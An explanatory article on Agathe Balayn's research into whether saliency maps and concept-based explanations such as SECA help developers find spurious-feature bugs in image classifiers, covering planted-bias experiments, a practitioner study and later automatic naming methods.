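# Agathe Balayn's research on using explanations to find bugs in computer vision models

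## Before 2021: the claim that explanations reveal a model's mistakes

Agathe Balayn is a computer scientist who studies how people build, evaluate and govern machine learning systems. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she did her doctoral research at Delft University of Technology from 2019 to 2023 and joined Microsoft Research in New York in October 2024. In September 2026 the research centre RC Trust announced that she was joining its Compliant and Accountable Systems group (Wilking, 2026). Between 2021 and 2023 she published three studies on whether explanations of an image classifier's decisions can help the people who build it find out what is wrong with it. She wrote all three with Jie Yang and Alessandro Bozzon of Delft and other co-authors.

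An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy on pictures they held back for testing. A classifier can score well on this test by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the developers' pictures, then make mistakes on pictures where that feature is missing. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) give the example of models that distinguish benign moles from malignant ones, which performed well during development but were inaccurate on dark skin because of biases in the data.

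Software engineering distinguishes between a failure and a bug. A failure is observable behaviour of a model that differs from the requirements, such as the wrong verdicts on dark skin. A bug is the cause of the failure, and so the thing to correct, which in this case is the skewed data.

Some failures don't show up as errors. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, a study in which eighteen practitioners used explanations to search for bugs, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built a bird classifier with a deliberate flaw. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no picture of any other species did, so the classifier learned to identify the woodpecker by the cactus. This bug causes an implicit failure when the classifier correctly labels a woodpecker on a cactus, because it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. It also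 causes an explicit failure, which lowers the accuracy figure, when the classifier mislabels a woodpecker because the picture has no cactus. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, nearly all the woodpecker pictures will contain a cactus and the accuracy will stay high.

The cactus is a spurious feature, one that correlates with a class in the training data but is irrelevant to that class. A feature can also be relevant but not enough to identify the class, as when the same classifier recognised monk parakeets by the colour green alone.

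To catch an implicit failure, a developer needs some view of what the model uses, which explanation methods are said to provide. This claim is old but still current. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) opens with the statement that explanations help users understand and diagnose computer vision models. But when Balayn and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2023, they found almost no work that had rigorously verified that explanations help with debugging.

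### Saliency maps

The explanation that researchers have studied most for image classifiers is the saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that most influenced one prediction. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe the basic recipe. Given an image x, the network computes a score for every class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Take the score S for one class, say "gila woodpecker", and ask of each pixel how much S would change if that pixel changed very slightly. That quantity is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, and the map is simply all the derivatives laid out as an image:

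M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Bright spots are pixels where a tiny change affects the score a lot. If they cluster on the cactus, the developer has reason to be suspicious.

Raw maps tend to show bright pixels scattered over the picture with no obvious pattern. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that those pixels might really affect the network's decision, but they conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply at very small scales. To illustrate this, they moved in small steps from one photograph to a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly.

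If the value at one point is that unstable, an average over the neighbourhood should mean more. SmoothGrad therefore makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of M(x + noise) over the n copies

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel value range gave the best-looking maps on the network tested, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

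Nobody had an independent record of which pixels the network used, so Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background and, in images with two objects, whether the map for each class marked the right one. This standard is awkward for finding bugs, because if a network relied on a cactus to recognize a bird, a map that correctly marked the cactus would look worse than one that marked the bird.

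How the map is displayed also matters. Some methods multiply it by the image itself, which gives a sharper picture but erases pixels with the value zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces this noise to random samples that fall outside the range of valid values, and puts its share as high as 12.6%.

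This bears on faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A clean map is easier to read than a speckled one, but the 2017 experiments could not show whether it is also more faithful.

### From one picture to a whole class

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. A developer usually wants a global explanation of how the model behaves across many images, and working one out by hand from saliency maps is laborious. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of saliency maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a developer would have to look through many pictures and form an impression.

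Their alternative lets the user ask about a concept, a nameable visual element such as "striped". The method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, and for stripes and zebras it goes as follows:

1. The user collects pictures of striped things, plus a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each picture.
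3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, TCAV computes whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Formally this is a directional derivative, the same idea as in a saliency map but taken along a concept instead of a pixel.
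5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise. If it would rise for 80 pictures out of 100, the result is 0.8.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Some of the results on two widely used networks were unsurprising, such as the relevance of stripes to "zebra" and of red to "fire engine". A developer would want to know about others, such as that arms were relevant to "dumbbell" and the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

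The user has to collect example images for each concept. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, put the number at 50 to 150 per concept. That may be high, since Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept for the dumbbell test. The more serious limit is that the user has to think of the concept first. A developer who doesn't suspect that cacti are involved won't collect pictures of them. Combinations of concepts are harder still, because each picture has to show all the parts cleanly.

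*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reports that 10 to 20 examples of a concept are enough for TCAV. It introduces a method, ACE, that finds concepts automatically, so the user doesn't have to guess which ones to test or supply examples of them. ACE takes a set of images from one class and cuts each into patches at three levels of detail, roughly textures, object parts and whole objects. It runs every patch through a network and groups patches that produce similar activations. After dropping the outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes a TCAV score for it.

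Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an implicit failure. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 of the class's training images and found a jersey in 48. They also scattered patches of each class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. Jerseys on a blank background were apparently enough for the network to predict "basketball", and for 20 of the classes it still assigned more than 80% of these collages to the original class.

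ACE, however, returns groups of patches without names, so someone has to decide what the patches in each group have in common. A group of orange patches, for example, could represent jerseys, the colour or a team. People do not always agree. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe groups of patches in one word, on average 56% of them chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. Balayn and colleagues' main complaint in 2021 was that the user still has to interpret the patches.

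### Do people find the bug?

An explanation method can be faithful and still not help the person reading its output. Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this with a ground truth they controlled. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each image, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were correct. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy collapsed, the network had been relying on the caption rather than the picture. TCAV scores closely tracked the results.

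Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps of the same networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The test used two kinds of map, one of which was SmoothGrad. The maps led people to the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The most direct test of the debugging claim before Balayn's first study on the subject was *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, presented in 2020 by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, who also worked on SmoothGrad, TCAV and ACE. They studied which explanation methods work for which bugs, grouping the bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the images the model receives once in use. They then planted four bugs and examined the maps that about fifteen methods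 produced. Separately, 54 participants judged dog-breed classifiers with the same four kinds of bugs.

| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the maps showed | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | All birds against a sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Weight on the background | Doubt, but no firm rejection |
| Mislabelled training images | Wrong labels on 10% of the images | Nearly the same picture as with correct labels | Rejection, mostly because of wrong predictions |
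| Reset parameters | Fresh starting values in place of learned ones, layer by layer from the top | Almost no change in one family of methods | Rejection, mostly because of wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothing, given to models trained on other data | In some settings, a close visual match with maps from the proper model | Rejection, because of wrong predictions |

The maps did well on the background bug, the one that resembles the cactus. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so a faithful map had to mark the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two reference masks, on a scale where 1 means identical and a random map scores close to 0. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a mask adjusted for how each method treats the background alone. Against a stricter mask, which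 puts all the weight on the background, thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two fell below 0.08. The first comparison is generous because it partly measures a method against its own output, but the two comparisons agree for most of the methods.

The participants did less well. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model they saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of map (plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The sound model received median ratings of 4 with plain gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The model that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3, so with Integrated Gradients its median rating was the same as the sound model's. Most participants said that the maps had failed to highlight the part of the image they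 expected, but some of them recommended the flawed model anyway.

For the other three bugs, the participants relied mainly on the predictions. A beagle labeled as another breed is obviously an error, even without a map.

In comments published by the NeurIPS conference, one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that participants could give only one reason for each verdict. A wrong label is more obvious than an odd-looking map, so participants would tend to cite the label even when both had influenced them. The reviewer suggested asking only about images that the model had classified correctly, which would have isolated implicit failures. Another reviewer objected that earlier studies had already shown people relying on predictions and ignoring explanations, and that the paper gave too little information about what participants knew of machine learning or the training data. Adebayo and colleagues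 noted that people know what dogs look like, and might rely more on explanations in a task where they cannot judge the answer themselves.

They had also focused on methods that assign importance to parts of the input, and thought that other kinds, including concept-based ones, might suit debugging better. Their initial exploration of TCAV, a concept-based method, looked promising. The following year, Balayn and her co-authors used concepts in SECA, a method that keeps the saliency maps and asks people to name what the maps highlight.

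## 2021: turning saliency maps into statements about named concepts

SECA takes a trained image classifier and a set of images, and produces a ranked list of concepts, each paired with a predicted class and a score for how strongly the two are associated, such as "cross, ambulance, 0.39". A developer can scan the list for surprises or check a particular suspicion, such as whether the classifier recognises ambulances by a stripe and a flashing light together.

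The name stands for SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis. Balayn and colleagues leave the naming to hired annotators and the counting to software.

### The five steps

1. SmoothGrad produces a saliency map for each image in a random sample. Another local explanation method could take its place.
2. Crowd workers see each image with its map. They draw boxes around the things they recognise in the salient areas, give each a one-word name, and add attributes such as colour or texture. A map that marks a pedestrian's hair might yield "hair", "black" and "short".
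3. Software merges the vocabulary. It corrects spelling and converts each term into a word embedding, a list of numbers that puts words of similar meaning close together. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and renames each term after the one nearest the centre of its cluster, so that "tooth" and "teeth" become one concept.
4. The results go into a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. A cell holds 1 if annotators found the concept in a salient area and 0 if they did not. "Hair", "black" and "black hair" each get a column.
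5. Statistical tests link the columns to the classes that the model predicted.

For each concept, SECA applies a chi-square test, which compares how often the concept and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It keeps concepts with a p-value below 0.05 and ranks them by a typicality score, Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in the table of counts. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Since a concept is either present or absent, the "min" term equals 1, so V is √(χ²/n).

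In an invented sample of 100 images, a model predicts "ambulance" for half and "van" for the other half. Each cell shows the actual count, with the count expected by chance in brackets.

| Predicted class | Cross salient | No salient cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 40 (22.5) | 10 (27.5) |
| Van | 5 (22.5) | 45 (27.5) |

Every cell is 17.5 away from its expected count. Squaring that difference, dividing by the expected count and adding up the four results gives a χ² of about 49.5. V is then √(49.5/100), or about 0.70.

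V has no sign, so "cross" and "NOT cross" get the same score, and a developer has to look at the counts to see which class the cross is associated with. V also fails to flag concepts that the classes share. If wheels were salient in 40 ambulances and 40 vans, V would be 0, even if the classifier failed completely on vehicles without wheels. SECA therefore also reports how often each concept appears in each class.

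To test combinations of concepts, SECA adds columns for the absence of each significant concept and for pairs joined by AND, then repeats the tests. It uses two other tools to find longer combinations. One of them, association rule mining, searches for sets of concepts that tend to occur with a class and scores them by lift. In the example, the model classifies 40 of the 45 images with a salient cross as ambulances, a share of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for all images. The lift is 0.89/0.50, or about 1.78. A lift of 1 would mean no association, and 2 is the maximum when the two classes are equally common.

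Decision trees, which sort images by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, can find more complex rules, but they need more data than SECA usually has. In one task the table had 78 visual elements and only 300 images, and the tree overfitted, meaning it picked up patterns that were in the sample only by chance. Balayn and colleagues recommend using only the tree's first few levels in such cases.

### Tests with planted biases

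Nobody knows for certain what a network has learned, so Balayn and colleagues tried to control what theirs learned. They used photographs of pedestrians labelled female or male, and two sets of photographs from ImageNet. One ImageNet set showed lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish), and the other showed ambulances and moving vans. They either added text to the pedestrian pictures or selected them so that the sexes faced different ways. For the ImageNet sets, they trained a ready-made network further on those classes alone. They expected this to make it rely more on backgrounds, since nearly all the sharks are in the sea and many of the tench are held by an angler.

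| Images | Planted bias | Some of the concepts found, with V |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Date for one sex, date and time for the other | hour 0.93, minute 0.93 |
| Pedestrians | White dates for women, yellow for men | yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
| Pedestrians | Combinations of date, time and city name | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50, city AND hour 0.45 |
| Pedestrians | Combinations of text colour and date or time | yellow hour 0.60, white minute 0.53 |
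| Pedestrians | Women from behind, men from the front | hair and neck 0.6 to 0.7, cheek 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lobster, shark, tench | Fine-tuning | water 0.70, face 0.65, grass 0.58, trees 0.47, plate 0.35 |
| Ambulance, van | Fine-tuning | light 0.61, cross 0.39, road 0.32 |

The scores of around 0.5 for combinations are better than they look. In the city test, half the pictures of women contained a time and a city name, and none of the pictures of men did. If the variants were equally common, "city AND hour" could score at most about 0.58.

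Concepts that seemed irrelevant all scored below 0.2, which Balayn and colleagues adopted as a noise threshold. One was "coat", at 0.19, which the maps highlighted because coats were next to the text. They based the threshold on the results, but it is sensible. With dozens of concepts and many more pairs to test, some will pass a 0.05 significance level by luck. In a two-class task with 300 images, an unrelated concept would reach a V of 0.2 only about once in 2,000 tests.

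The stamp tests are less demanding than a score of 0.93 suggests. Only one sex's pictures contained an hour, so once annotators named it regularly, it was bound to be statistically linked to a class. The tests therefore check whether the saliency maps marked the text. A useful control would have been to test a network trained on unstamped pictures with the stamped ones, to see whether "hour" dropped off the list, but the paper doesn't report one. It also contradicts itself on which sex's pictures carried the time, though V would be the same either way.

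For the fish task, the paper compares the fine-tuned network with the network before fine-tuning. It states that background concepts such as water and plate were not relevant before fine-tuning, but its results for that network list water at 0.60 and white plate at 0.31. Fine-tuning therefore raised scores that were already well above the noise threshold. Grass, trees and faces are better evidence, since they appear only in the list for the fine-tuned network. The vehicle result is weak because lights and crosses are parts of an ambulance, and the only background concept listed is the road.

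Balayn and colleagues also ran ACE, which groups image patches without naming them. They kept a group only if at least five of its ten example patches showed a recognisable concept. For the fine-tuned fish network, that left two groups, "white or light grey" and "white or beige". The white might have come from plates, faces or hands, so a developer could not tell which pictures to replace. ACE also tended to return features that the classes shared, such as the wheels of ambulances and vans.

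SECA's lists were clearly more useful than ACE's, but people had named the contents of 300 images per task for SECA, while ACE worked automatically and its patches were labelled only afterwards. The comparison therefore shows that human naming adds a lot of information, not that SECA's statistics are better than ACE's.

### What the annotation costs

To find out how many images SECA needs, Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 per task. They used 400 as a reference and drew samples of 20 to 400 from the rest. With 300 images, SECA recovered nearly all the reference concepts that scored above 0.2, and V was off by 0.026 on average. For concepts above 0.4, 100 images were enough. These figures measure whether a small sample agrees with a larger one from the same annotators, not whether either describes the network correctly.

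The authors did the annotation themselves in these experiments and in all the tests with planted biases, and they knew which biases they had planted. A separate experiment on the fish task used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Three workers annotated each batch of ten images, taking 28 minutes each on average, so 300 images would require about 42 hours of work in total.

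The workers' annotations produced most of the expected background concepts, including water, grass, trees and plates. But at the finest level of detail, only about half of the concepts derived from the crowd matched one from the authors' annotations (precision 0.48), and about two fifths of the authors' concepts were missing (recall 0.61).

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce", and the software that compared the lists often failed to match these terms. Some workers were more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin.

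That explanation is plausible, and recall rose to 1.0 when the authors' terms were merged into broad categories. But precision rose only to 0.57, and the paper supports its explanation with examples rather than a manual recount. Mismatched words would also cause errors in ordinary use, because SECA merges terms by their embeddings. It put lobster antennae in a cluster with network equipment, and it split human heads between two clusters, one of which then looked irrelevant. The crowd's V scores differed from the authors' by 0.18 on average, almost as much as the noise threshold.

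Whether the fine-tuned fish network seems to recognise sharks by the animal or by the sea depends partly on how finely people name what they see. Individual parts of the shark scored about 0.65 or less, lower than the concept "water". When the parts were merged into a single concept, "shark" scored 0.83 and the background scored 0.74.

### Doubts about the evidence

Balayn and colleagues took near-perfect accuracy on the training pictures as a sign that a network had learned the planted bias, but a large network can fit its training pictures in other ways, including by memorising them. Kim and colleagues' test on pictures without captions was a stronger check. The tasks also had only two or three classes each, and Balayn and colleagues acknowledged that more classes might require more images.

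A deeper problem is that a salient region can be named in several ways. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, give the example of a map that marks a cat's nose, where the network might be using the nose, the texture of the fur or the whiskers. SECA's annotators record colours and textures as well as objects, but that helps only if these vary independently. In the fish results, "grass" and "green grass" both score 0.58. If the grass in the pictures is nearly always green, counting cannot show whether the network uses the plant or the colour.

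Bianchi and colleagues also found a flaw in showing annotators the whole picture, as SECA does. Annotators who can tell what the picture shows tend to name that, writing "soccer field" when only some grass is highlighted. Bianchi's team instead hides everything outside the salient area and turns the labelling into a guessing game.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested four other concept-based methods and found problems that apply to SECA to different degrees. Those methods take their concepts from a separate labelled dataset, and the choice of dataset changed the explanation. For the same network's "hockey arena" class, the explanation used grandstands and ice rinks with one dataset, and playthings and roads with another. SECA largely avoids this problem if its sample comes from the pictures the classifier is meant for.

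It is harder to dismiss their finding that many concepts were more difficult for a network to learn than the classes they supposedly explained. All five of the top concepts for "bathroom", including toilet and shower, were harder to learn than "bathroom", so it's doubtful that a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a shower. SECA has no test for this, and V measures correlation, so a plate could score well merely because it surrounds whatever the network uses.

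People can also take in only a limited number of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to check which concepts were present in a picture. Participants found 72% of them when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's answer 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. SECA's lists for the fish task have at least 32 ranks, although a developer can read just the top ones.

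Even a network built to predict from named concepts may use them in ways their names don't suggest. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that first score concepts such as "curved beak" and then predict a bird species from the scores. These models typically exceed 70% accuracy. Classifiers trained on human annotations of the same concepts reach only about 37%, so the models' scores must contain information that the concept names don't describe.

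### Automatic naming since 2021

In 2021 Balayn and colleagues wrote that software could not yet take over the annotation. Their example was a segmentation model, which divides a picture into labelled regions. It marked an entire ambulance as one object, labelled it a bus, and did not label its stripes or lights.

Software can now do much of this work. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, gave four multimodal language models a picture with a box drawn on it and asked for a one-word label, which is close to the task SECA's workers do. Choosing from a fixed list on one dataset, the models named 62 to 89% of whole objects correctly, but only 16 to 51% of object parts. On a dataset with about 3,000 possible labels, the best model was correct on 27% of objects and 44% of parts. These scores count only exact matches, which is a harsh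 standard, as SECA's own crowd results showed. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well do better. Still, developers need accurate part labels to distinguish a lobster's claw from the whole lobster.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, estimate that such models' tags for whole images reach about 50 to 80% of human quality. Other methods don't query a language model. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes one that uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical space, to score 20,000 common English words against a group of images and pick the best match.

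Naming concepts automatically introduces its own errors. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 named concepts from highlighted pictures of skin, and apparently interpreted marks left by the highlighting as meaningful. A version of SECA that fed saliency maps to a language model would run the same risk. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which deals with text models, warns that a generated name can sound convincing even when the evidence for it is weak. It addresses this by checking each name against the examples and separately testing whether the model uses the concept.

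*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest automatic counterpart to SECA. One model writes a caption for every image, another extracts the objects and descriptions, and clustering merges synonyms to produce a table of ones and zeros like SECA's. SPELUNKA audits models that retrieve images for a text query by checking whether a concept is more common among the top results than in the whole collection. For the query "good", one model favoured smiling faces.

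Parent and colleagues also show why imperfect annotation can be good enough. Suppose the captions mention a concept in a share a of the images that contain it, and wrongly in a share b of those that don't. Then, on average:

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

With a at 0.6 and b at 0.1, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 10, in the same direction. The same reasoning applies to SECA's crowd workers, who missed many things, but it holds only if the error rates are the same in both groups of images. They might differ if an annotator expects women to have long hair and can see that the pedestrian is a woman.

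SPELUNKA describes everything in the picture instead of using saliency maps. This avoids the maps' noise but doesn't show what the model used on a particular image. Other researchers have worked more directly with the network's internal activity. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues cut out patches where this activity is high and sort them into groups, which remain unnamed. In a matching game, 216 people assigned these patches to the right group 95% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier automatic method.

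Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced links between features inside vision transformers, a type of network that has become common since SECA. They found links between graffiti and freight cars, and between bird feeders and hummingbirds. To check that such features matter, they disabled the ten most strongly connected ones for each class, which cut one network's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22. Disabling random features did not lower it. People still have to look at example images to work out what a feature represents.

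The biggest advance on SECA is SAIA, an agent that runs experiments, which Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues introduced in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). SAIA uses a language model to propose a feature the classifier may rely on, generates or edits pictures to add or remove that feature, measures the change in the classifier's score, and revises the proposal. It can distinguish reliance on grass from reliance on the color green because it can generate pictures of brown grass.

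Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each built to lower its score when a chosen feature was missing. They therefore knew the right answers for certain, unlike Balayn and colleagues. SAIA's results also indicated that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers and that an object detector for driving relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians. When a model needed two features together, SAIA found both in 80% of cases, but when either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after the first. These percentages come from only five models of each kind. SAIA also depends on the quality of the generated pictures, and assumptions built into the language model can limit which features it tests.

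None of this determines whether an association is a bug. Water may be fair evidence for a shark, while a plate is poor evidence for a lobster. Parent and colleagues leave that judgement to people, as do Li and colleagues. Developers were also meant to make it when using SECA, but none took part in the 2021 experiments. Balayn and her co-authors involved developers the following year.

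## 2022: eighteen practitioners search for bugs with explanations

To see what developers would do with SECA's lists of concepts, Balayn and colleagues built an interface that combined the lists with saliency maps and accuracy figures. They then watched 18 machine learning practitioners use it to examine a flawed bird classifier.

The interface was a design probe, a working tool that researchers build to learn how people would use a technology. Balayn and colleagues used 18 interviews to help design it. They showed practitioners pictures and predictions from a hypothetical scene classifier and asked how they would decide whether the classifier was ready for use. In some interviews they also showed mock-ups of the probe, which they revised after each session.

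The practitioners tended to form a suspicion from one image and then check it against others. Some wanted statistics on how often the model used a given concept, and suggested having crowd workers or object detectors label the images, which is close to what SECA does.

### The probe

The probe had five pages:

- A confusion matrix, which is a table showing how often the classifier took one species for another. Clicking on a cell, such as goldfinches mistaken for grosbeaks, opens four columns of pictures with their saliency maps. Two columns hold the mistakes in each direction, and two hold the correct predictions for each species. SECA's concepts for the two species appear on the same page.
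- A page of global explanations, with SECA's concepts for the whole set of pictures and for each species.
- A query page, where users can look up a concept or a combination of concepts and see how often it occurs in each cell of the matrix.
- A "wiki" of expert knowledge, which lists relevant and irrelevant features for each species.
- A dashboard with accuracy figures, saliency maps and queries on one screen.

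Each concept on the global page had three scores. If the classifier used "cactus" in 20 pictures out of 100, the frequency score was 20%. If it was right about 5 of those 20, the second score was 25%. The third was SECA's typicality score. Balayn and colleagues drew the scores as bars because practitioners in the earlier sessions had struggled with numbers.

A few of those practitioners had also wanted to ask what-if questions, such as what the model would predict if the cactus weren't there. A feature for editing pictures on demand was too complex to build, so the query page instead let users compare pictures with and without a cactus. This comparison gives weaker evidence than an edited picture would, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

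The probe's pages had no fixed order because Balayn and colleagues wanted to see which explanations people would choose, and a set sequence would have steered them towards particular ones. They told participants that no page depended on another. But the probe gave no help to people who didn't know where to begin, and some felt overwhelmed at first.

### The task

Participants read that an intern had built a classifier for ten bird species, for a company that wanted to help bird lovers identify the birds they see. The intern had fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image network, on pictures collected through Google. The internship was now over, and each participant had to decide whether the company could deploy the classifier and, if not, how to improve it first.

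| Planted bug | What the researchers did | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cactus identifies the gila woodpecker | Paired this species alone with cacti in training, but left some test pictures without one | Explicit or implicit, depending on whether a cactus is present |
| Water identifies the hooded merganser | Gave this species watery backgrounds in both the training and the test pictures | Implicit |
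| Red identifies the pine grosbeak | Chose training pictures of the red males | Explicit, because the females are yellow and look like American goldfinches |
| Green identifies the monk parakeet | Made it the only green bird in the training pictures | Mainly implicit |
| Training pictures differ from those in real use | Mentioned in the brief that the pictures came from the web, and described a different setting for deployment | Appears only after deployment |

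Six of the participants had built at most one computer vision model. Five others had less than four years of experience building them, and seven had more. Balayn and colleagues recruited the participants through their own networks, professional social networks and referrals. Balayn reports in her doctoral thesis, *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (2023), that only about one in twelve requests to take part in her research succeeded, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

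None of the participants had the knowledge of birds that the task required, so the probe included the wiki. This gave everyone access to the same information, but it also made part of the task easier than it would be at work, because the cactus is not hard to spot with one page listing what the classifier uses and another listing what is irrelevant. All but one participant used this kind of knowledge, though not consistently. Two people correctly worked out that the classifier had missed the difference in body colour between gila and hairy woodpeckers, but they didn't open the wiki for the pine grosbeak, where they would have learned that males and females differ in colour.

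### How many bugs they found

Each session lasted an hour. Participants thought aloud while the researchers noted which pages they visited. Whenever someone identified a bug, the researchers asked how they would fix it. A bug with a suitable correction earned one point, and a well-described bug without a suitable correction earned half a point. On average, participants identified 3.5 bugs with corrections, and the most successful found 7. Balayn and colleagues describe two-thirds of the participants as successful, but they don't define success.

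These figures probably overstate what people would find alone. After letting participants explore freely, the researchers raised four specific failures with all of them, and the paper doesn't separate the bugs found before this from those found afterwards. When participants got stuck, the researchers sometimes told them how others had used the explanations, which was enough for them to find bugs. Balayn and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that future tools need only provide hints, but it also means that some of the successes depended on the researchers' help. The scoring also didn't deduct points for wrong diagnoses, which several participants made.

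Three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two bugs each. They didn't want to look for bugs by examining features, and one cared only about "unknown unknowns", unanticipated errors that a model makes with high confidence. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their plots. It is unclear whether the average of 3.5 includes them. If it doesn't, adding them would lower the average to about 3. Leaving them out also exaggerates the finding that people with computer vision experience generally found more bugs than people without.

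The quality of the proposed corrections is more encouraging than their number. Five participants suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female pine grosbeaks, so that the classifier could learn each appearance separately. Three blamed the way the intern had processed the pictures, because low resolution or too much background could hide the differences between similar species. Balayn and colleagues considered these suggestions more precise than those from the earlier interviews, but the two sets are hard to compare because the interviews dealt with a hypothetical scene classifier.

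In one failure, the classifier mistook a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants, both highly experienced, proposed a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no second example to compare it with. Some less experienced participants thought rare failures weren't worth investigating. More experienced ones objected that an error may be rare only because the test set contains few pictures of that kind, and could still do harm.

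### Using local and global explanations together

Participants cross-checked saliency maps against SECA's lists. Some noticed something odd in a few maps and looked for it in the global list or in the maps of more pictures. Others started with a surprising concept in the list and opened individual pictures to see whether the classifier seemed to use it.

One mistake shows why both were useful. The classifier had labelled an American goldfinch, a yellow bird, as a pine grosbeak, scoring the grosbeak 0.92 and the goldfinch 0.03. From the global explanations, participants learned that the classifier recognised grosbeaks by the colour red. When they opened the picture, they saw that its brightness made part of the goldfinch look red. They couldn't have found this cause in the global explanations, which had no entry for brightness, and the picture alone would not have told them how much red mattered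 for grosbeaks in general.

All but one participant preferred pictures to text, which they found slower and more tiring to interpret. But they didn't know the names of a bird's parts, so they also used the text to make sense of the saliency maps. The most experienced participants mostly kept to saliency maps because they already knew them, while the less experienced moved more freely between types of explanation. An earlier probe for data in tables, GAMUT, had found instead that people who knew more about explanations used a wider variety of them. Balayn and colleagues suggest that even experts in computer vision have had little practice with global explanations in words.

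Most participants also preferred to compare two species at a time, starting from a cell of the confusion matrix. This is a natural way to investigate a particular mistake, but a feature that separates two species may matter little to the classifier overall. Only one participant recognised this problem, and that person was paralysed by the worry that correcting one mistake would cause others elsewhere in the matrix.

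### What they missed

Participants rarely thought of implicit failures unless the researchers nudged them. They looked for low accuracy and frequent confusions in the matrix, and often forgot that the model could also have problems with a species it classified accurately. Some found implicit failures by chance. While investigating a mistake, they looked at the columns of correct predictions beside it and saw that the maps highlighted something irrelevant there too.

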